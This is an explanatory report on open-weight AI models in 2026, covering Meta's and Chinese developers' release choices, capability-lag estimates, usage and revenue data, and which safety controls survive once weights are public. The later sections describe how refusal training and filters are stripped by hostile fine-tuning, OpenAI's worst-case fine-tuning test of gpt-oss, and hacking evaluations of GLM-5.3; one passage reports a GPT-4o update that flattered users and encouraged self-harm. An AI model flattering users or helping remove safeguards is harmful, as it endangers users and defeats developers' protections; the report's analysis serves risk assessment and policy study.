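Meta began moving away from open weights while it was still publishing Llama. In April 2025 it released two versions of Llama 4 but withheld the most powerful version, Behemoth. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that advanced AI would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, as the successor to Llama.

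Luong gives a competitive reason alongside the safety one. Meta was concerned that Chinese developers, DeepSeek in particular, had used Llama to improve their own models. By then Meta had also formed an expensive new team to build leading models and wanted paid products from it. Safety may have mattered as well, but Meta's interest had changed, because giving Llama away had made sense when it lowered the price of other companies' products, and Meta now had a product of its own to sell.

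Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta published weights again when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it made by compressing Muse Spark 1.2. The model fits on a single consumer graphics card and carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

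Zuckerberg explained Meta's return to publishing model weights in a 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that it is dangerous to let a few companies control advanced AI, and that "extreme concentration of power" is not a safe answer to AI's risks. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's more than 6,500 words, and none of "advertising". Zuckerberg gave AI's dangers as a reason to publish models, though a year earlier he had given them as a reason for caution about open models.

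His commercial position could account for both views. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning tens of billions of dollars a year from closed models, so free alternatives from Meta would hurt them far more than they would hurt Meta. His requests to the US government mostly suit Meta too. He wants looser limits on training data and, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, he wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. But he opposed restrictions on foreign open models, even though they would remove Meta's strongest open-weight competitors. That gives some reason to think he believes part of the argument.

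Meta also promised that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* doubts both Meta's willingness and its ability to do what the essay promises. Glimmer alone is weak evidence of a new policy, because Google and OpenAI had already published small models while selling larger ones. Publishing the weights of a full-strength Muse Spark would be better evidence.

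### Selling chips

Nvidia benefits whichever company wins this competition, as long as the winner uses Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 it released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model designed to run on its own hardware. Nvidia doesn't need to earn anything from the model itself, because it can profit from chip sales. For example, if free models led businesses to buy an extra $1 billion of chips and Nvidia kept half of that as profit, the $500 million would be $200 million more than the cost of half a year of research at MiniMax's level.

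Open weights also give Nvidia more customers. If two or three closed developers served the whole world, they could bargain hard over chip prices or design their own chips. Thousands of businesses that run their own models each have much less bargaining power.

A model that runs best on another company's chips would have the opposite effect. Z.ai says it tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model it released in August 2026, entirely on Chinese-made chips. If many businesses adopted such models, Chinese chip makers could gain customers abroad, as Nvidia hopes to with Nemotron. This is one reason American officials see Chinese open-weight models as a matter of state power as well as commerce.

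### The claim of a Chinese state strategy

Luong writes that China "has opted to go all in" on open models, with support from every level of the state. The government's 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and the national AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Three regions offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the state subsidises businesses' use of models.

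The House committees go further and call the publication of weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They say state funding lets developers bear heavy losses until customers can't easily leave. They compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The committees quote China's cabinet, the State Council, calling for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The second quotation matches the alleged plan almost exactly, but it shows only what some researchers advised or observed, which is weaker evidence than a government order.

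If the state were paying companies to win customers abroad, one might expect them to charge less than their computing costs. Z.ai's hosting business did so in the first half of 2025. By 2026 both listed developers charged more than it cost them to serve customers, and their losses came from research. Cheap electricity could make these margins look better than they are, but only somewhat. If electricity, after a 50% discount, made up 5% of MiniMax's cost of serving customers, paying the full price would have cut its margin from 18% to about 14%. It is also unclear how much developers use the regions with the discounts, where data centres ran at only 20–30% of capacity.

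The committees point to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing as ways of covering the losses. But the stock market has been a large source of money for MiniMax. The company raised HK$4.82 billion when it listed and HK$16.04 billion from a sale of shares and bonds in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. The total, about $2.7 billion, is nine times its adjusted loss for the half-year. State funds may have been among the buyers, but the shares nearly doubled on their first day of trading, so private investors were probably eager as well. Z.ai's shares had risen by more than 800% at their peak. With investors this willing, a developer could run losses for years without state help.

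The order of events also points to a larger role for the companies than the committees describe. Luong's figures, from the research organisation Epoch AI, show Chinese open models growing from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 and outnumbering closed Chinese ones from 2023, two years before the AI+ Initiative. Luong describes the government promoting open models to the world after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, which suggests that officials took up a practice companies had already found useful. ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, has kept its leading models closed, so the state evidently doesn't require every company to publish.

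Chinese developers also published weights because they had fewer advanced chips than their American competitors and were little known abroad. Publishing let other companies run the models on their own servers and let outside engineers improve them, and a popular model helped a new company attract staff and investors. Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argue that open models let Chinese companies share abilities and spread the cost of development. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, says the company aims to give more people better AI at lower cost, and although this is a sales pitch, MiniMax's prices are consistent with it.

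China's leaders present openness as cooperation. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3, President Xi Jinping said that AI development should be no "solo performance by a single country", as Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. This diplomacy can also serve a desire for influence. The US government also links open models with influence. The White House's 2025 AI plan says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

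The House committees and the Commission's paper both argue for a stronger American response. American developers of closed models would gain from limits on their Chinese competitors, and the committees consulted some of those developers. The evidence of subsidies is good despite these interests. The evidence that the state planned the releases to create dependence is much weaker, and Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach is a genuine strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity. The Chinese companies' own interests would explain most of the releases, and the state has made them cheaper and wants the influence they bring.

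### Stricter licences and limits on overseas access

The committees see the stricter licences as a sign that the "monetization phase" of the strategy has begun. But Meta also gave its models away and then closed them, without a state plan. Z.ai's shareholders, large research bill and below-forecast revenue are enough to explain why it would want large users to pay.

Commercial motives would less easily explain government limits on model exports. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials from China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed such limits over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). According to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, the officials asked whether the limits should cover both open-weight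 and closed models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. They worried, among other things, that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws for use against China.

The talks followed other controls. In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in May the government tightened its checks on foreign deals involving Chinese technology. In June Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, though it has since lifted the restriction on Fable.

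Limits on open-weight models would seriously hurt Chinese developers. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, and much of its reputation abroad rests on models that people can download. The limits would also undo the worldwide reach that the alleged strategy is meant to achieve, unless Beijing thinks foreign users already depend on Chinese models enough to pay for access. Reuters reported no decision, and months later the House committees still described the limits as something Beijing had reportedly considered. If China does adopt them, they could keep the next Qwen or GLM model inside China, but anyone who has already downloaded the current models could go on running them.

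## How far use has moved from proprietary to open-weight models

OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens OpenRouter's American customers requested in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to figures from the House committees' investigation. Yet Anthropic, which publishes no weights, took in more money in its latest reported quarter than in the whole first half of the year. That would not have happened if customers were abandoning proprietary models in large numbers. The two facts are consistent only if one separates what open-weight models can do, how much people use them, what people pay for them and which models companies choose to publish.

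### The capability lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI used it to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a three-month lag from January 2023 to October 2025.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch finds the best open-weight model then available and the last date on which that model would have matched the best model of any kind. The lag is the number of days since that date, and Epoch averages it over the period.

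Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, gives a simplified example of the lag. It scores 151.60, between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.71), released on 13 November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), released five days later. On these scores, K2.6 caught up with the leaders of mid-November five months later. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model, so if none had been published in the meantime, it would have passed six months by 28 May.

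Epoch's headline figure is shorter because an open-weight model can count as level with a closed one despite a lower score. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled results and counts the two models as level if the open-weight one wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four. That two-month difference is larger than the reported rise from three months to four. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

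The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simpler method on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. He measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first proprietary model to score as high. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4's score, was 3.4 months behind in June. But this measures the lag only on release day, when it is smallest. Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

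Both indexes rely mostly on public tests, which developers can tune a model to. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would be nearly eight. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. Epoch's figure leaves out closed models without enough public results, including some that companies hold back.

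Governments have measured the lag too. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about eight months across five fields, including mathematics and software development, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

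AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on longer simulated attacks. One takes 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks, but got less far in the network attack than even Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task.

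The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

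| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026, reported by The Decoder | Chinese and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
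| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's October figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. A month later, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that no one could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview had five months before. Epoch's figure and the committees' claim may both be true, since a model can catch up faster in one skill than across a whole index.

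Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in general grew slightly, while AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking shrank, so the estimates don't show these models steadily catching up. Use of them changed far more over the same period, so a shrinking lag can't be the main explanation. More likely, the models became good enough for particular jobs, and a company whose work doesn't need the newest capabilities loses nothing by using a model that is six months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

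### Requests on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes data on which models its customers use, so journalists and officials rely on it heavily. Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025. They have held more than 30% every week since 8 February 2026 and reached 46% in one week, according to CNBC figures cited by The Decoder. Omni's *Kina dominerar redan på stor AI-plattform i USA* reports that in July Bloomberg put the Chinese share of tokens used by American companies above 60%.

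CNBC's and Bloomberg's figures count Chinese models, while the House committees' 60% counts open-weight ones. Some models belong to only one of these groups, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, which is Chinese but which Epoch lists as available only through an API, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight but American. The figures also differ in whose requests they count. They all point to a large increase on this one platform, but the difference between 46% and 60% doesn't measure a month of growth.

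OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that is happy with one supplier has little need for a router. AI Central's newsletter *The Undercut* notes that programming makes up more than half of the traffic. Its headline claim, that Chinese models captured nearly half of American companies' AI traffic, is based on a peak on OpenRouter, not on figures for the whole country. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the 13th most used model on OpenRouter, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, although OpenAI is one of the two largest sellers of AI in the world.

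OpenRouter handled 47.1 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 15 June. If customers paid an average of $2 per million tokens, which is probably too high, they would spend about $4.9 billion a year at that volume, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter.

Token shares also don't show how much customers spend. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and an OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper. The table shows how each price difference would affect spending if 60% of tokens went to open-weight models.

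| Price of open-weight tokens | Their share of tokens | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 60% below proprietary models | 60% | 38% |
| 90% below | 60% | 13% |
| One thirtieth | 60% | 5% |

A platform's customers can get most of their text from open-weight models and still spend most of their money on proprietary ones. Lower prices also encourage people to use more tokens. If a company moves a job to a model at a tenth of the price and runs it three times as often, its token count triples while its bill falls by 70%.

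Price per completed task is a better measure of cost than price per token, because a weaker model may need more tokens. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on average, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so other hosts may charge more or less. Both models were cheaper, but the savings from GLM-5.2 were far smaller than the thirtyfold figure suggests.

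### Downloads

OpenRouter's data leaves out anyone who runs a model on their own servers. Uren quotes the House committees' warning that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason. Download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, partly fill this gap. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on the first 20 or so pages of the committees' report. Alibaba's Qwen passed 700 million downloads in January, according to a16z, a venture capital firm.

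Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same files every time it starts, and a company may download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers. Someone else may download it and never run it.

Counts of fine-tuned versions are a somewhat better measure of use, because making one takes some work. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face built from Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to data that the investment firm Sequoia Capital cites in *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

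These numbers compare open-weight models only with each other, because closed models such as GPT-5.5 can't be downloaded. They show developers moving from Llama to Qwen, which is a shift from American to Chinese models. a16z's claim that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones similarly leaves out every developer who uses only Claude or GPT. a16z also invests in start-ups that would benefit if the US government supported open models. A survey could measure a move away from proprietary models by asking the same companies each year what share of their AI work runs on each kind.

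### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told Congress

Documents and briefings that the House committees obtained from three American companies show some of the self-hosted use that public counts miss. The committees chose the companies as illustrations, so these cases can't show how common such use is.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility".

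These are large numbers of customers but modest numbers of tokens. If an exchange takes 2,000 tokens and a summary 5,000, Airbnb uses about 1.4 billion tokens a day. Over a week, that would be 0.02% of OpenRouter's traffic in June. A year's use would cost about $2.6 million at GPT-5.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, or about $72,000 at DeepSeek's price of $0.14 for V4 Flash. Airbnb runs its own versions, so its real bill is different, but the example shows how a company can rely on an open-weight model every day and barely affect anyone's sales figures.

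DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each, so the total could be as little as $125,000. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor's users thought they were using a proprietary American model, and in one sense they were, since Anysphere doesn't publish Composer 2's weights. Anyone comparing proprietary and open-weight use would have to decide which category it belongs in.

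Other companies have described their switches directly. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, runs 1,200 AI agents on Chinese models and halved its AI spending, according to AI Central. These are clear moves away from proprietary models, but successful switches are more likely to be reported, since a company that tried to switch and gave up has little reason to publicize it.

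The US government may soon produce a better count. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is discussing a plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials intend it to discourage such use, so companies would have reason to report as little as the rules allowed.

### Revenue

Proprietary companies are far ahead on revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion in September. The open-weight developers Z.ai and MiniMax had a combined run rate of $2.4 billion in August, about 2% of Anthropic and OpenAI's total.

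That comparison understates open-weight use. The two developers charge much less, so each dollar they earn represents more tokens. If their prices were a tenth of the American companies', their 2% of revenue would correspond to about a fifth as many tokens as the American companies sold. They also earn nothing when other hosts or customers run their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish no comparable figures, so the comparison omits their sales.

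But revenue is a test of whether customers are leaving proprietary models. If open-weight models were replacing them across the market, OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would be falling or at least flat. Anthropic's sales grew quickly while Chinese models took over much of the usage on OpenRouter. OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled in the autumn, but published figures can't show whether its customers went to open-weight models, to Anthropic or to no other provider.

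Price pressure may still grow. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models, as suppliers move from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Customers who pay by the token have a reason to use cheaper models for jobs that don't need the best one. The first sign of a broader shift might therefore be lower prices for proprietary models, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than a loss of customers.

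### Which models companies publish

The strongest models remain closed. AISI has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and a closed model has led its tests throughout. Meta and Alibaba have kept some of their best models closed, while Moonshot and Z.ai still publish the weights of theirs, though with stricter terms for large users.

According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The supply of strong open-weight models therefore depends on a few Chinese developers. In July, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported signs that both Washington and Beijing planned to restrict such models. If new releases stopped, the lag would grow by a day every day, as in the K2.6 example.

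### Which uses have moved

The evidence for a shift to open-weight models is strongest for routine, high-volume work at companies with their own engineers. Customer support, summaries and much everyday programming suit these models because the work is repetitive, a fairly good answer is enough, and someone can usually check the result. Programming is the most contested of these uses, since it makes up most of OpenRouter's traffic and is also a large part of Anthropic's business. Companies therefore probably give the simpler programming jobs to cheap models and keep the difficult ones for Claude.

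Some of this work is new and takes nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. For example, summarising every support call may not have been worthwhile at a few dollars per million tokens, but it is with a cheap model. Published figures don't separate new work from replacements like Lindy's, but the growth in proprietary revenue suggests that much of the work is new.

People who use chatbots for themselves show much less sign of shifting to open-weight models. ChatGPT kept gaining users through 2026, and a cheaper model gives users of a free chatbot little reason to leave. The most demanding work has also mostly stayed with closed models, since open-weight models' lag of several months matters most there.

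Companies that have moved can also move back. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told them it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX also has a commercial reason to make the change, because it develops its own Grok models with Cursor's help.

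## What developers lose control of when weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other hosts take over some of the controls that a hosted provider has, and the rest disappear. For example, Moonshot has no technical means of stopping Cursor from using Cursor's model built on Kimi K2.5, and it cannot see what Cursor's customers ask that model. After publication, a developer relies mainly on how it trained and tested the model beforehand.

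### Which controls survive

| Control | When another company hosts the model | When users run their own copy | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | The host sees them | Nobody outside sees them | Requests to its own service |
| Blocking users | The host can close accounts, but users can go to another host | Nobody can | Accounts on its own service |
| Updating the model | The host decides whether to install a new version | The user decides | It can offer a new version |
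| Withdrawing the model | The host can drop it | Nobody can | It can close its own service and download page |

A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and a business that wants a safe chatbot for its customers has good reason to use them. But anyone who has the model can easily switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also explain that open-weight models are hard to trace because people alter them and pass them on, often across borders, so the copy that causes harm may be several steps removed from the original.

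In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. If the model had been open-weight, most hosts would probably have installed a correction, but anyone could have kept using the faulty version.

Withdrawing a model after release does even less to restore the developer's control. Casper and colleagues report that people download OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, more than 3 million times a month. At that rate, if OpenAI had found a serious danger and taken the file down a week after release, people would already have downloaded it about 700,000 times. Even if only one in a hundred of those downloads produced a lasting copy, 7,000 copies would remain, and anyone with one could put the model back online. Removing the file would still make the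 model harder for casual users to find.

A hosted provider can release a model, watch what happens and correct its mistakes, while a developer of open-weight models has to find them before release. The open-weight developer must also allow for whatever people learn to do with the model in later years.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training doesn't remove what a model learned about a subject in pre-training, so an attacker can undo the refusals by changing only how the model responds. If the developer removes the dangerous material before pre-training, the model never learns it, and an attacker has to collect the material and train the model on it.

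For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a training set and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then acted as attackers, training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the equivalent of about 2,000 books. The models substantially resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pre-training. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. It took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

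The models in the study were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. Larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses and may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. The study measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm. It also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. This is a serious weakness now that companies sell models as agents that search the web.

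Filtering doesn't always work, either. OpenAI found a version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and does little about narrow topics within a field or general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. O'Brien co-wrote both the experiment and the review, so the review's fairly favourable view of filtering is not independent. But Casper and colleagues do report the failures, and they add that developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes the successes and failures hard to compare.

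Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter out of training data. Protecting a computer and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, so a developer that removed everything useful to attackers would probably make the model worse at the ordinary programming most paying customers want. A failed filter is also expensive to fix, since the developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

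### Training that withstands fine-tuning

A developer can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. In one common design, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples and measures how quickly the harmful ability appears. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the next simulated attack progresses more slowly, while also training the model on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. But a real attacker may use a method the developer never simulated. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards added after pre-training have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

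Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any such defence, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. How much this helps depends on whether each person who wants to misuse a model has to do the fine-tuning themselves. Suppose a defence raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $5,000 to $50,000. Few individuals would pay that, but one well-funded group could pay it once and publish the altered weights. If 1,000 people then downloaded them, the cost would be $50 per person. People have already shared thousands of open-weight text models that they fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

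The defence also has a drawback for honest users. Airbnb and Anysphere chose open-weight models partly because they could adapt them, and a model that resisted all further training would be of little use to them. Ideally, a model would resist only harmful fine-tuning, but an attacker could try to disguise harmful fine-tuning as harmless.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since a developer can't count on its safeguards surviving, it can test the model without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as an attacker with OpenAI's own skills and computing power, and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking,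 they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

After this training, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level of danger at which its rules require stronger safeguards. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models, but not substantially so. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

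Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang takes the study to mean that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, while OpenAI concluded that any increase would be marginal. The scores are consistent with both views. gpt-oss added little because rival models had already come close to the experts, which is reassuring about this release but less so about open-weight models in general.

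The test reflects what attackers can do better than an ordinary safety test does, because it measures the model after someone has tried to make it dangerous. It can still miss dangers, because OpenAI tested only two fields, judged its own product and used 2025 methods, while the weights will be available to people with better methods. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

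### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai faced this problem when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An article carried by traeai reports that Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Z.ai then published the weights.

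*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed no Chinese developer had done so before. The article also reports that Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run outside the model, so they protect Z.ai's own service but not downloaded copies, which keep only the trained refusals.

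Two weeks of hosted access can reveal faults in a model and give defenders a short lead, but it shows little about misuse, because vetted security firms are unlikely to behave like criminals and Z.ai could watch only the partners it had chosen. Anthropic gave defenders a longer lead. Users of Mythos Preview had more than four months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and they found more than 10,000 in critical software.

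GLM-5.3's licence lets anyone run, alter and redistribute the model, with one added condition. According to noze's article *GLM-5.3*, companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement would apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have the staff to monitor misuse themselves. It does little to prevent misuse because it leaves out smaller hosts and people who run their own copies. It may help Z.ai commercially, though, since the company wants global cloud providers to share revenue with it and the review gives it leverage.

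In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which it had published in June, and that every improvement came from post-training. The new model scored more than twice as high as the old one on tests of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than it expected, although Axios reports that it had trained the model on hacking tasks. Two months of further training had made weights that anyone could already download much better at hacking. Few attackers have Z.ai's engineers and computers, but anyone testing GLM-5.2 for the worst case in June would have had to predict this improvement to get it right.

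### What CAISI and Anthropic found

In July, CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking up to then, and about four months behind the American frontier across its hacking tests. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is based on different tests.

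Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison are available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by months, but it could still be the best hacking model available to a criminal who can't get access to the restricted ones.

In one of its own tests, published on 29 September, Anthropic had models try to build complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better. In another test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed every time.

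Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of human attention over a day. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours to combine two known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic reported the new flaws to the browser's maintainer.

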